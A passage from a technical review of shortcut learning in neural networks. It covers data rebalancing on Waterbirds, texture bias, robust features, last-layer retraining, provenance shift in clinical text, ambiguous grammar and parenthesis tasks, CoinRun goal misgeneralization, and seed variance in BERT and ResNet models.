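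The approach takes a lot of computation, since the model has to evaluate every input once for each possible label, and it doesn't always help. Li, Kumar and Pathak compared LDA, a simple generative classifier, with logistic regression, its ordinary counterpart, on artificial data with a shortcut that was right 90% of the time. When the core feature varied little within each class (a standard deviation of 0.15), LDA almost ignored the shortcut after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When they raised the standard deviation to 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data, even though the core feature alone would still have been right about 95% of the time. LDA divides each feature's weight by its variance, so with unlimited data the larger standard deviation would raise the shortcut's influence relative to the core feature from about 5%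 to 80%.

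## Changing the correlations in labelled training data

A network relies on a shortcut partly because the shortcut predicts the training labels. A designer can weaken that correlation by rebalancing the data, adding examples that break it, or editing the inputs. These methods work well on image benchmarks where the designer knows the shortcut and has labelled it. They help less on hospital records, and nobody has a dependable method for shortcuts the designer doesn't know about.

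### Rebalancing Waterbirds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of forests, oceans and lakes. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water backgrounds and 95% of landbirds appear on land backgrounds.

| | Land background | Water background | Total |
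|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

(Some later papers print the same four counts with land and water swapped. The table follows Sagawa and colleagues, who give waterbirds on land as the smallest group.)

A classifier that uses only the background labels 4,555 (3,498 + 1,057) of the 4,795 images correctly, or 95.0%. It misclassifies the other 240, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. There are three common ways to weaken the correlation between background and label.

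The simplest method is to discard images until every group is the size of the smallest. That leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images, less than 5% of the dataset, and guessing the bird from the background is then right half the time. Balancing only the backgrounds within each kind of bird would leave 480 images and make the background equally useless for telling the birds apart, but landbirds would still outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one.

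Reweighting keeps all the images and draws from the four groups equally often during training. Each waterbird on land then appears about 62 times as often as each landbird on land.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_f \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. In practice, the training program keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high. The weights therefore depend on how badly the network is doing on a group, while in reweighting they depend only on the group's size.

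Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared all three in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in their study and the earlier one.

| Method | Sagawa and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.7% | 85.5% |
| Discarding | not tested | 89.1% |
| Reweighting | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 87.1% |

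In the second study, the standard deviation between runs was 1 to 3.4 points, so the three balancing methods are roughly tied. The two studies differ most on standard training, by almost 22 points. Both used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, but Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set. This wider search probably explains much of the gap. If so, a designer who can measure worst-group accuracy may gain more from tuning than from rebalancing.

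Measuring worst-group accuracy requires labels for the background as well as the bird. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy, averaged over four datasets, fell by 10 to 24 points depending on the method. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

It is surprising that 224 images are enough, but the network had already learned a great deal from ImageNet, and Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may be too easy. Balancing did less well on MultiNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or neither. Negation words such as "never" are more common in contradictions, so a model can use them as a shortcut. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.0%, compared with 69.6% for reweighting, 68.9% for discarding and 67.6% for standard training.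 Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing is too drastic here because the negation words help with only a small share of the examples.

### When reweighting has no effect

A large network can fit every training image, including the exceptions, by memorising them. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so reweighting the groups barely changes it. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds until they classified every training image correctly. Worst-group accuracy on test images was 60.0% with standard training and 76.9% with group DRO. With a strong penalty on large weights, which prevents a perfect fit, worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% with group DRO but fell to 21.3% with standard training, because a network that can't fit every image gets the lowest average loss by fitting the smallest groups poorly.

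Theory gives a reason to expect discarding examples to work differently from reweighting them. Without regularisation, a linear classifier approaches the widest-margin boundary, which depends only on the examples nearest to it. Reweighting those examples doesn't move the boundary, but discarding can, because it may remove some of them. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing the data by discarding examples can lower the worst-group error of such classifiers when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

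Idrissi and colleagues found the same pattern in deep networks. When they allowed only weak regularisation, average worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell by 12 points for reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for discarding data.

Balanced groups can still hide variation within a group. The 56 waterbirds on land belong to particular species, and waterbirds in later data may belong to others. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species in the minority group, and most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. Its method, which extends group DRO to allow for shifts within each group, was more robust to this change.

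### Adding counterexamples

A designer can add images that break the pattern instead of discarding images that fit it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) generated versions of Waterbirds with different shares of mismatched backgrounds, and one version with every bird on plain grey. They tested the networks trained on these versions on both ordinary Waterbirds images and images of birds on grey.

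| Training images | Worst group, ordinary backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| No mismatches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| 5% mismatched | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 50% mismatched | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| All birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Raising the share of counterexamples from zero to 5% increased accuracy on ordinary backgrounds by 35 points, and raising it from 5% to 50% added another 18. A small number of counterexamples can therefore be worth collecting even if a balanced dataset isn't feasible.

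The last row shows that deleting a shortcut from the images can reduce accuracy. A network trained only on grey backgrounds can't learn to associate forests with landbirds, yet its worst-group accuracy on ordinary backgrounds was almost 17 points lower than that of the network trained on balanced data. This is probably because it never trained on birds in front of varied scenery. If so, pasting the cows and camels onto random backgrounds should work better than cutting the backgrounds out.

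### Replacing the texture of every image

Networks can also use texture as a shortcut. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) measured how much networks rely on it with 1,280 images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22% of those from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

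They then used a style-transfer program on every photograph in ImageNet, keeping the overall layout but replacing the surface with the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, texture is a poor predictor of the label, but shape is mostly preserved. After training on it, the same architecture classified test images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. The test images were made with a different style-transfer method, so the network couldn't have simply learned to undo the one used in training.

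As a control, Geirhos and colleagues checked that the rewriting had removed the texture cue by using networks that process only image patches of at most 9 by 9 pixels, and so can't combine distant parts into a shape. The figures below are top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct label is among the network's five highest-ranked labels.

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
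|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| Patches of 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Networks can classify ImageNet images fairly well from small patches alone, which helps to explain why ordinary networks learn so little about shape. Small patches are nearly useless for classifying the stylised version of ImageNet.

Training the network only on stylised images lowered its top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both datasets raised accuracy to 74.6%, and further training on ImageNet alone raised it to 76.7%, slightly above the original. Joint training also lowered the error on a benchmark of 15 kinds of image corruption, such as noise, fog and blur, from 76.7 to 69.3 (on a scale relative to a reference network), although none of the corruptions appeared in training. These results do not establish whether reliance on shape caused this improvement.

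Geirhos and colleagues started the stylised training from a network that had already learned ImageNet, according to the paper's appendix. The experiment therefore shows that new data can shift a trained network from relying on texture to relying on shape, but it is weaker evidence about what a network would learn from stylised images alone.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, modified datasets using patterns that are invisible to people, unlike the changes made by stylisation. They were trying to explain adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them. They proposed that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label, and that the tiny changes alter these patterns.

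In their definitions, a feature $f$ assigns a number to each input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and the label $y$ is $-1$ or $+1$. The feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0,$$

and robust if it stays useful after the worst change $\delta$ from an allowed set:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \; y\,f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. To build a dataset in which mainly robust features predict the label, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

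1. They trained a network adversarially, which means on images altered at each step to fool it. Such a network has to rely on robust features.
2. For each training image $x$, they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels until the network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to $x$.
3. They gave the adjusted image the label of $x$.

The features that the robust network uses now predict the label. Everything else in each image comes from the randomly chosen starting image, so it should carry no information about the label. The control used the same procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

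| Training data and method | Ordinary test images | Images under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original, standard training | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Original, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% |
| Robust dataset, standard training | 85.4% | 48.2% |
| Control dataset, standard training | 87.7% | 0.8% |

A network trained in the standard way on the robust dataset withstood nearly half of the attacks, so vulnerability depends partly on the data. This network was still much less robust than the one used to create the dataset.

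A second experiment tested whether non-robust features alone are enough to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image very slightly, so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, and then labelled it with that class. To a person, the images look mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "cat". Networks trained on these images correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test images when the new classes were random, and 43.7% when each class always became the same other class. Guessing would give 10%. The second result is more striking because the visible features in that dataset also predicted the training labels, and a network relying on them would misclassify ordinary images. The networks must therefore have learned a good deal from patterns that people cannot see.

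These features don't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues note that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't exploit them and from which a new network can't learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. The training results hold even if some adversarial examples are bugs, and they show that a designer can learn only so much by looking through a dataset. Building the robust dataset also required a network that already relied on the desired features, so the method can transfer that reliance to a new network but can't create it from a description of the features.

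### Learned but underweighted features

The grey-background column in the table of Waterbirds variants shows that all the networks could recognise the birds. Even the one trained without mismatched backgrounds classified about 94% of the worst group correctly when the background was grey. That network had learned the core feature but gave the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for an image is close to the sum of its scores for the background alone and the bird alone, so a strong response to a forest can cancel a correct response to a duck.

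This suggests a fix that takes little compute, called deep feature reweighting. The method trains the network as usual, freezes every layer except the last, and retrains the last layer on a small held-out set in which the groups are balanced. The last layer only forms weighted sums of the features that the earlier layers compute, so retraining it amounts to logistic regression on those features. Deep feature reweighting matched or beat the best existing methods on standard benchmarks. It also reduced large ImageNet networks' reliance on background and texture within minutes on a single graphics processor.

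Kirichenko and colleagues also used the stacked images in which Shah and colleagues had found networks ignoring the harder half. The top half showed a zero or a one, which served as the shortcut, and the lower half showed the core feature, which was another digit, an item of clothing or a vehicle. When the shortcut was always right in training, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%. For digits and clothing, a classifier fitted to the frozen last-layer features could still recover the core feature with high accuracy, so the networks had learned about the lower half even though their answers didn't depend on it.

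The exception was vehicles, the hardest of the three. The frozen features contained enough information about the vehicle when the shortcut was wrong for 1% of the training images, but not when it was perfect. A few counterexamples in the original training data can therefore be useful even if the designer plans to reweight the features later, because they make it more likely that the network learns a core feature to reweight.

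### Features that training drops

No choice of last-layer weights can help if the core feature is missing from the last hidden layer. For example, if that hidden layer represents only the background, a cow on sand and a camel on sand produce the same activations, so any last layer will give them the same label.

Sometimes the information is present in earlier layers but is lost before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) retrained the classifier on features selected from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

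Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, argue that a network can also permanently lose features during training. They consider a network pretrained on a mixture of several kinds of data and then adapted to one of them. A feature that correlates with the label in one part of the mixture almost always correlates with it in the whole mixture, because the correlation disappears only if the other parts cancel it exactly. The network may still fail to learn the feature if similar features already provide the same information about the training labels. Yang and colleagues call this an information saturation bottleneck.

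They argue that ordinary fine-tuning has the same limitation as retraining the last layer. If fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly, from $w$ to $w'$, the new network is approximately

$$f(x; w') \approx f(x; w) + \sum_j (w'_j - w_j)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_j}(x; w).$$

The derivatives on the right are fixed functions of the input, and fine-tuning only sets how much of each to add. Fine-tuning can combine many more features than the last layer can, but they all come from the pretrained network. According to Yang and colleagues, a small dataset is almost never enough to recover what pretraining has lost.

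Their argument rests on a theoretical counterexample and a reinterpretation of published experiments. It shows that features can disappear even with unlimited data and a target task that was part of the pretraining mixture, but not how often this happens. The approximation also fails if fine-tuning changes the weights a lot. The Waterbirds results are compatible with the argument, since those networks had already learned about birds from ImageNet. A designer can check whether a particular network has learned what it needs for the task by training a linear probe on its frozen features with balanced data. If the probe's accuracy is high, reweighting can work. Low accuracy suggests that a feature is missing and that the network needs different training data.

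### Hospitals and other sources

Outside benchmarks, classifiers commonly use the source of a record as a shortcut. The pneumonia classifier, for example, recognised hospitals by the metal tokens in their scans. In text, a characteristic abbreviation can also reveal which hospital a clinical note comes from.

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, studied what happens when the relationship between source and label changes, which they call provenance shift. If $Z$ is the source and $Y$ the label, then $P(Y \mid Z)$ differs between training and use. One of their examples is a hospital that first contributes notes chosen because they are likely to mention drug abuse, and later sends all its notes. A model that has learned to associate the hospital with drug abuse will then overestimate it. The model needn't know the source directly, because it can infer it from the part of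 the text that has nothing to do with the label, $X^{\perp}$:

$$P(Y \mid X^{\perp}) = \int P(Y \mid Z)\,P(Z \mid X^{\perp})\,dZ$$

The model's ability to recognise the source, $P(Z \mid X^{\perp})$, carries over to new data, but the first factor changes, so the source no longer indicates the same thing about the label.

In the main experiments, each dataset had two sources, and positive labels were about four times as common in one as in the other. With labels and sources both evenly split, guessing the label from the source alone was right about 80% of the time in training. For the shifted test, Tan and colleagues reversed the relationship, so the same guess was right about 20% of the time. They compared 18 methods, and the table gives worst-group accuracy on the shifted test for some of them, averaged over five runs.

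| Method | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Death in hospital, from notes | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| Repeating examples from small groups | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% |
| Discarding examples from large groups | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |
| Group DRO | 84% | 36% | 50% | 57% |
| Last-layer retraining | 85% | 35% | 58% | 60% |

Simple balancing did best on average, and most of the more elaborate methods barely improved on standard training. But even the best of the balanced models had below-chance accuracy, under 50%, on the worst group when predicting death. Last-layer retraining made no clear difference there, although it was very effective on Waterbirds. The study covers only two sources at a time and one direction of shift, so other methods may do better in other settings.

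Tan and colleagues also varied the strength of the relationship in the test data. Worst-group accuracy fell roughly linearly as the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources moved away from its training value, with $R^2$ between 0.86 and 0.97. They recommend measuring this line before deployment so a hospital can estimate a model's accuracy from changes in how common the condition is at each source.

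The same mechanism can make additional data harmful. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its own 1,000 scans, 20% of which show a disease. Every scan has the same source, so the source can't help the model tell sick patients from healthy ones. If the hospital adds 1,000 scans from a specialist clinic where 80% show the disease, the model can use the source as a shortcut and guess the diagnosis correctly 80% of the time. Tan and colleagues cite several earlier studies, including Compton and colleagues (2023), in which adding data sources harmed performance through spurious correlations of this kind. Balancing the disease rates across sources before combining them would remove the shortcut, but it would mean discarding scans.

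### Shortcuts that nobody has labelled

Rebalancing requires a designer to suspect a particular shortcut, record it for each training example, and have at least some examples that break the pattern. The last requirement becomes harder to meet as the number of suspected shortcuts grows. One yes-or-no shortcut and two classes make four groups, but ten such shortcuts make 2,048. The 4,795 images in the Waterbirds dataset would then average just over two per group, and many groups would be empty.

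Group DRO can improve worst-group accuracy even when the shortcut labels are imperfect. In the CelebA celebrity portraits, hair colour is the target and gender is the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues ran group DRO without the gender labels, using "wearing lipstick" as a stand-in along with four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the true gender labels and 37.8% with standard training. A designer who knows only roughly what the shortcut is can therefore get most of the benefit, at least when the stand-in correlates strongly with the real shortcut.

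Some methods try to find the exceptions automatically. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, treats its mistakes as the examples that break the shortcut, and trains a second network on a dataset that repeats those examples many times. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, it improved worst-group accuracy on toxic comments from 61.3% to 67.8%, but made no difference on Waterbirds (85.6% against 85.5%) and did slightly worse than standard training on CelebA. It also needed group labels in the validation set, without which its average over the four datasets fell by almost 20 points. On the shifted tests of Tan and colleagues, it averaged 58%, one point above standard training.

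A more recent approach trains networks to learn more features, without specifying which. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained sets of networks in ways that push them to differ from one another. This overcame shortcuts in simple settings, with no special assumptions about the task, loss or architecture. For image classifiers, one version also produced features that worked better on unfamiliar data than those from a set of independently trained networks. In language modelling, no version did better than independent training. Even where the approach succeeds, someone still needs labelled counterexamples or knowledge of the task to decide whether to trust, for example, a network that relies on birds or one that relies on backgrounds.

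## When the training data fit more than one rule

With photographs, nobody can list every rule that fits the training data, so it is hard to tell which one a network has learned. Several groups have therefore designed small tasks with two known rules that agree on every training example and disagree on the OOD examples. A model's OOD answers show which rule it follows. Researchers can change the data, or only the random seed, and count how many models learn each rule.

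### Two rules for forming a question

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers on two grammar exercises. In question formation, the model turns a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. In tense inflection, it rewrites a past-tense sentence in the present tense, so it has to choose between forms such as "smile" and "smiles".

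Each exercise has a linear rule, which uses only word order, and a hierarchical rule, which uses sentence structure and is correct in English. For questions, the linear rule moves the first auxiliary to the front, while the hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary. For tense, the linear rule makes the verb agree with the most recent noun, while the hierarchical rule makes it agree with the subject.

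| Sentence | In training? | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Yes | Does my unicorn move the dogs…? | The same question |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | No | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |
| My zebra behind the peacock smiled. | Yes | smiles | smiles |
| My zebra behind the peacocks smiled. | No | smile | smiles |

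Qin and colleagues trained models on every version of the task, using the same 50 random seeds for each. All the models reached 100% accuracy on in-distribution tests. On the out-of-distribution questions, a model that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%.

The outcome depended on whether the training data included centre-embedded sentences, in which a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "the keys that unlock the cabinet are here". In right-branching sentences, such as the first one in the table, the extra clause comes at the end. A centre-embedded question would show which auxiliary to move, so the question-formation data could not include any. Instead, Qin and colleagues varied the statements in a side task where the model copies a statement. When the copied statements were all right-branching, or when there was no copying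 task, the model did not learn the hierarchical rule with any of the 50 seeds. When the copied statements were all centre-embedded, the models strongly favoured that rule.

This result is surprising because copying a sentence gives no information about which auxiliary to move. Qin and colleagues attribute it to next-word prediction. In right-branching sentences, the verb usually follows its subject closely, so nearby words are enough to predict it. In centre-embedded sentences, a network predicts better if it tracks which verb belongs to which subject, and it can then use the same information to form questions. Data for one task can therefore determine which rule a model learns for another.

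In tense inflection, the task itself can include centre-embedded sentences if the nouns before the verb are all singular or all plural. Qin and colleagues varied the share of centre-embedded sentences in the training set from 5% to 95% while keeping its size fixed. At 5%, most seeds scored below chance on right-branching OOD sentences and around chance on centre-embedded ones. Accuracy rose with the share, and by 50% most seeds did well on both. Clauses whose subject is the noun they modify, as in "the keys that unlock the cabinet", favoured the hierarchical rule more than clauses like "that the bear uses".

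### Complexity and diversity

Qin and colleagues call data complex if it contains centre-embedded sentences, and they measure its diversity by the number of distinct syntax trees. A syntax tree is the grammatical structure of a sentence, so "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have the same tree. The complexity of the data determined which rule the models learned, and its diversity determined whether they learned a general rule at all.

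To isolate the effect of diversity, researchers trained models on 50,000 questions and 50,000 centre-embedded statements to copy, changing only the number of different syntax trees among the statements.

| Distinct trees | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable | No general rule |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable | OOD accuracy swings, and seeds disagree |
| 50 or more | Stable | Hierarchical rule |

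Models trained on sentences with a single tree structure applied the hierarchical rule to sentences with the same or a similar structure, but answered at about chance (25%) on very different sentences. They had memorised patterns for particular structures. Every training set had the same number of examples, so another 50,000 sentences with the same few trees would probably not have helped.

Diversity also helped models learn the wrong rule. When 99% of the copied statements were right-branching, more variety among the remaining 1% made the models follow the linear rule more consistently. When Qin and colleagues removed that 1%, the models learned neither rule and fell back to about 25%. Adding varied data should therefore make a model behave more systematically on unfamiliar inputs, but not necessarily as its designer intended.

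### Mixed data and unstable runs

When the copied statements included both sentence types in substantial numbers, many runs never settled. Qin and colleagues measured OOD accuracy every 2,000 training steps and computed its total variation, the average change from one measurement to the next:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} |\text{Acc}_t - \text{Acc}_{t-1}|$$

Here $T$ is the set of measurements and $\text{Acc}_t$ is the accuracy at measurement $t$. A run that stays at 100% has a total variation of 0, while one that alternates between 20% and 80% has 0.6.

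In every mixture, the runs with stable OOD accuracy ended at either 0% or 100%. When one sentence type dominated, nearly all of them ended at the same value. With 10% right-branching statements, some seeds settled at 0% and others at 100%, and many more kept swinging between the two. An average over seeds would be misleading here, since it could be 50% even if no model scored near 50%.

In-distribution accuracy stayed perfect throughout these swings. The rule a model follows can also depend on how long it trains. On the original version of the question data, every run followed the linear rule when its training loss levelled off, and some runs moved towards the hierarchical rule only later. Earlier researchers named this delayed change "structural grokking".

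These models had a vocabulary of 72 words and learned from an artificial grammar, so the exact percentages and tree counts are weak evidence about ordinary text.

### Counting or nesting parentheses

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, varied the model instead of the data. Their transformers read a string of parentheses and answer true or false. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first $j$ of the string's $n$ symbols. The counting rule answers true if the totals match:

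$$o(n) = c(n)$$

The nesting rule also requires that closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones at any point in the string:

$$o(j) \ge c(j) \quad \text{for every } j$$

The table includes a cruder rule, which is to answer true whenever the string begins with an opening parenthesis. Some models followed this rule on unfamiliar strings.

| String | In training? | Counting | Nesting | First symbol |
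|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | Yes | True | True | True |
| `((()` | Yes | False | False | True |
| `)))(` | Yes | False | False | False |
| `())(` | No | True | False | True |
| `))((` | No | True | False | False |

The string `())(` has two opening and two closing parentheses, but its first three symbols include two closing parentheses and only one opening one. The OOD test consists of 1,000 strings of this kind. Li and colleagues treat "false" as the right answer to all of them, so the counting rule scores 0% and the nesting rule scores 100%.

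Researchers trained 270 models with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three strengths of weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. They trained each combination 15 times, varying the starting weights or the data order. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On out-of-distribution strings, their answers formed three clusters, corresponding to rules based on counting, nesting and the first symbol.

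Depth had a large effect. Each row of this table covers 90 models.

| Layers | OOD accuracy of exactly 0% | OOD accuracy of 90% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 |

One-layer models never learned the nesting rule, two-layer models tended to learn it, and three-layer models varied the most. Weight decay made behaviour more uniform, but it pushed two-layer models towards nesting and the others towards counting. Neither rule can therefore be called the simpler one for all transformers. The number of attention heads made no significant difference.

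Chance had a large effect too. Li and colleagues compared models that differed only in their starting weights or only in the order of the training data. Either change often moved OOD accuracy by 10 points or more, and in the most extreme cases by more than 90.

Li and colleagues conclude that following a rule is all-or-nothing. The one-layer models support this, but the deeper ones fit it less well. Of the 180 models with two or three layers, only 28 scored at least 90% and only about 20 scored below 10%, so most were in between. They also trained a second set of 79 models on question formation, with identical settings and different seeds. These models support the conclusion more strongly because they separated into a linear group and a hierarchical group.

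### A leftover heuristic

The first-symbol rule does not fit the training data. It classifies every true string correctly but only about half of the false ones, so its accuracy on in-distribution strings would be roughly 75%. Surprisingly, 18 models with at least 99% accuracy on those strings followed the rule on OOD strings.

All 18 models had one layer and were trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues suggest that these models contain a vestigial circuit, a mechanism that a network learns early in training and later overrides. On this account, the models learned to suppress the first-symbol heuristic on familiar strings, but the suppression failed on unfamiliar ones. Many one-layer models that ended up counting seem to have used the heuristic earlier in training. Weight decay, which tends to remove mechanisms that no longer reduce the loss, eliminated the heuristic from the final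 models. The evidence for the circuit is indirect because Li and colleagues inferred it from the models' behaviour and did not locate it inside the network.

If they are right, listing the rules that fit the training data is not enough to predict what a model will do elsewhere. Like the classifier that labels animals correctly only while a corner pixel is red, a model can use one rule on familiar inputs and another on unfamiliar ones. (The attention patterns that these models show on familiar strings do help to predict their OOD behaviour.)

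### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent chooses actions, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids obstacles and earns a reward only by touching a coin. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

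When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently but generally went past the coin to the end of the level. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the test in *CoinRun* (2023), and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. This was only slightly more than the 55.50% for a program that only moved or jumped to the right and got the coin by running into it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) trained agents with ten seeds and found that making the coin invisible hardly changed their rewards.

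Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the training levels. With just 2% of levels changed this way, agents missed the coin far less often on the test levels, and larger shares helped further. In the replication, agents could find a coin anywhere after training on levels with coins scattered over only the last fifth of each level.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game to reach a piece of cheese in the top right corner, and the agents still went to that corner when the cheese was moved. Placing the cheese at random within a small region around the corner during training helped, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This game needed more variation than the task behind the 2% figure, so that figure can't be used to estimate how many counterexamples another task needs.

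CoinRun also shows how easily a designer can overlook a rule that fits the training data. The coin in training lay beside a wall, so "go to the wall" fit the data too. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent kept moving right through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the agent's critic, the component that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The same training run had produced a rule for moving right and a different rule for valuing the wall, neither of which was about the coin.

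The data did not distinguish the coin from the right-hand end, but unlike the grammar models, these agents behaved consistently, learning to favour the right-hand end with every seed. In another maze, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They went to the gem 89% of the time, which resembles the preference for colour over shape that Hermann and Lampinen found in image classifiers. Ambiguous data can therefore lead to a predictable result if one feature is much more available than the other.

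Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity without giving any reward on the new levels. Their algorithm compared the training levels with unlabelled new ones and proposed two possible goals. A person then only had to choose between the goals by picking one of two pictures. The resulting agent got the coin 71.7% of the time. The algorithm is proprietary and was tested here on a single game, so it is hard to know how well it would work elsewhere.

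### Seeds in larger models

The best-known early evidence from language models comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI, a dataset for training models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier.

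The copies trained on MultiNLI all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on familiar data. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which contain the same words but differ in meaning. A model that uses word overlap as a shortcut will wrongly answer that one follows from the other. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Even the best copy did only modestly better than guessing, so training on this data pushed all of them towards the shortcut, and chance determined how heavily each one relied on it. Nobody had designed MultiNLI to be ambiguous, which makes this result more worrying than those from artificial tasks.

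The copies that did relatively well also differ in their weights from those that failed. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found the two groups in separate basins of the loss, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

Seeds had smaller effects on image classifiers. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on many more images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in parentheses. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions.

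| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On some altered images, the spread in accuracy across copies was more than ten times as large as on ordinary images, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on altered ones. Still, the copies differed by a few percentage points, rather than ranging from 0% to 100%. This is probably because accuracy on a broad set of photographs depends on many features, so variation in any one of them partly averages out.

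Networks also learn common features more consistently than rare ones. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (Jiang, Baek and Kolter, 2023) compared 20 small image classifiers and found that more of them had learned the features that appeared in more images. Each network was trained on a different random subset of the data, so the random seed was not the only source of variation.

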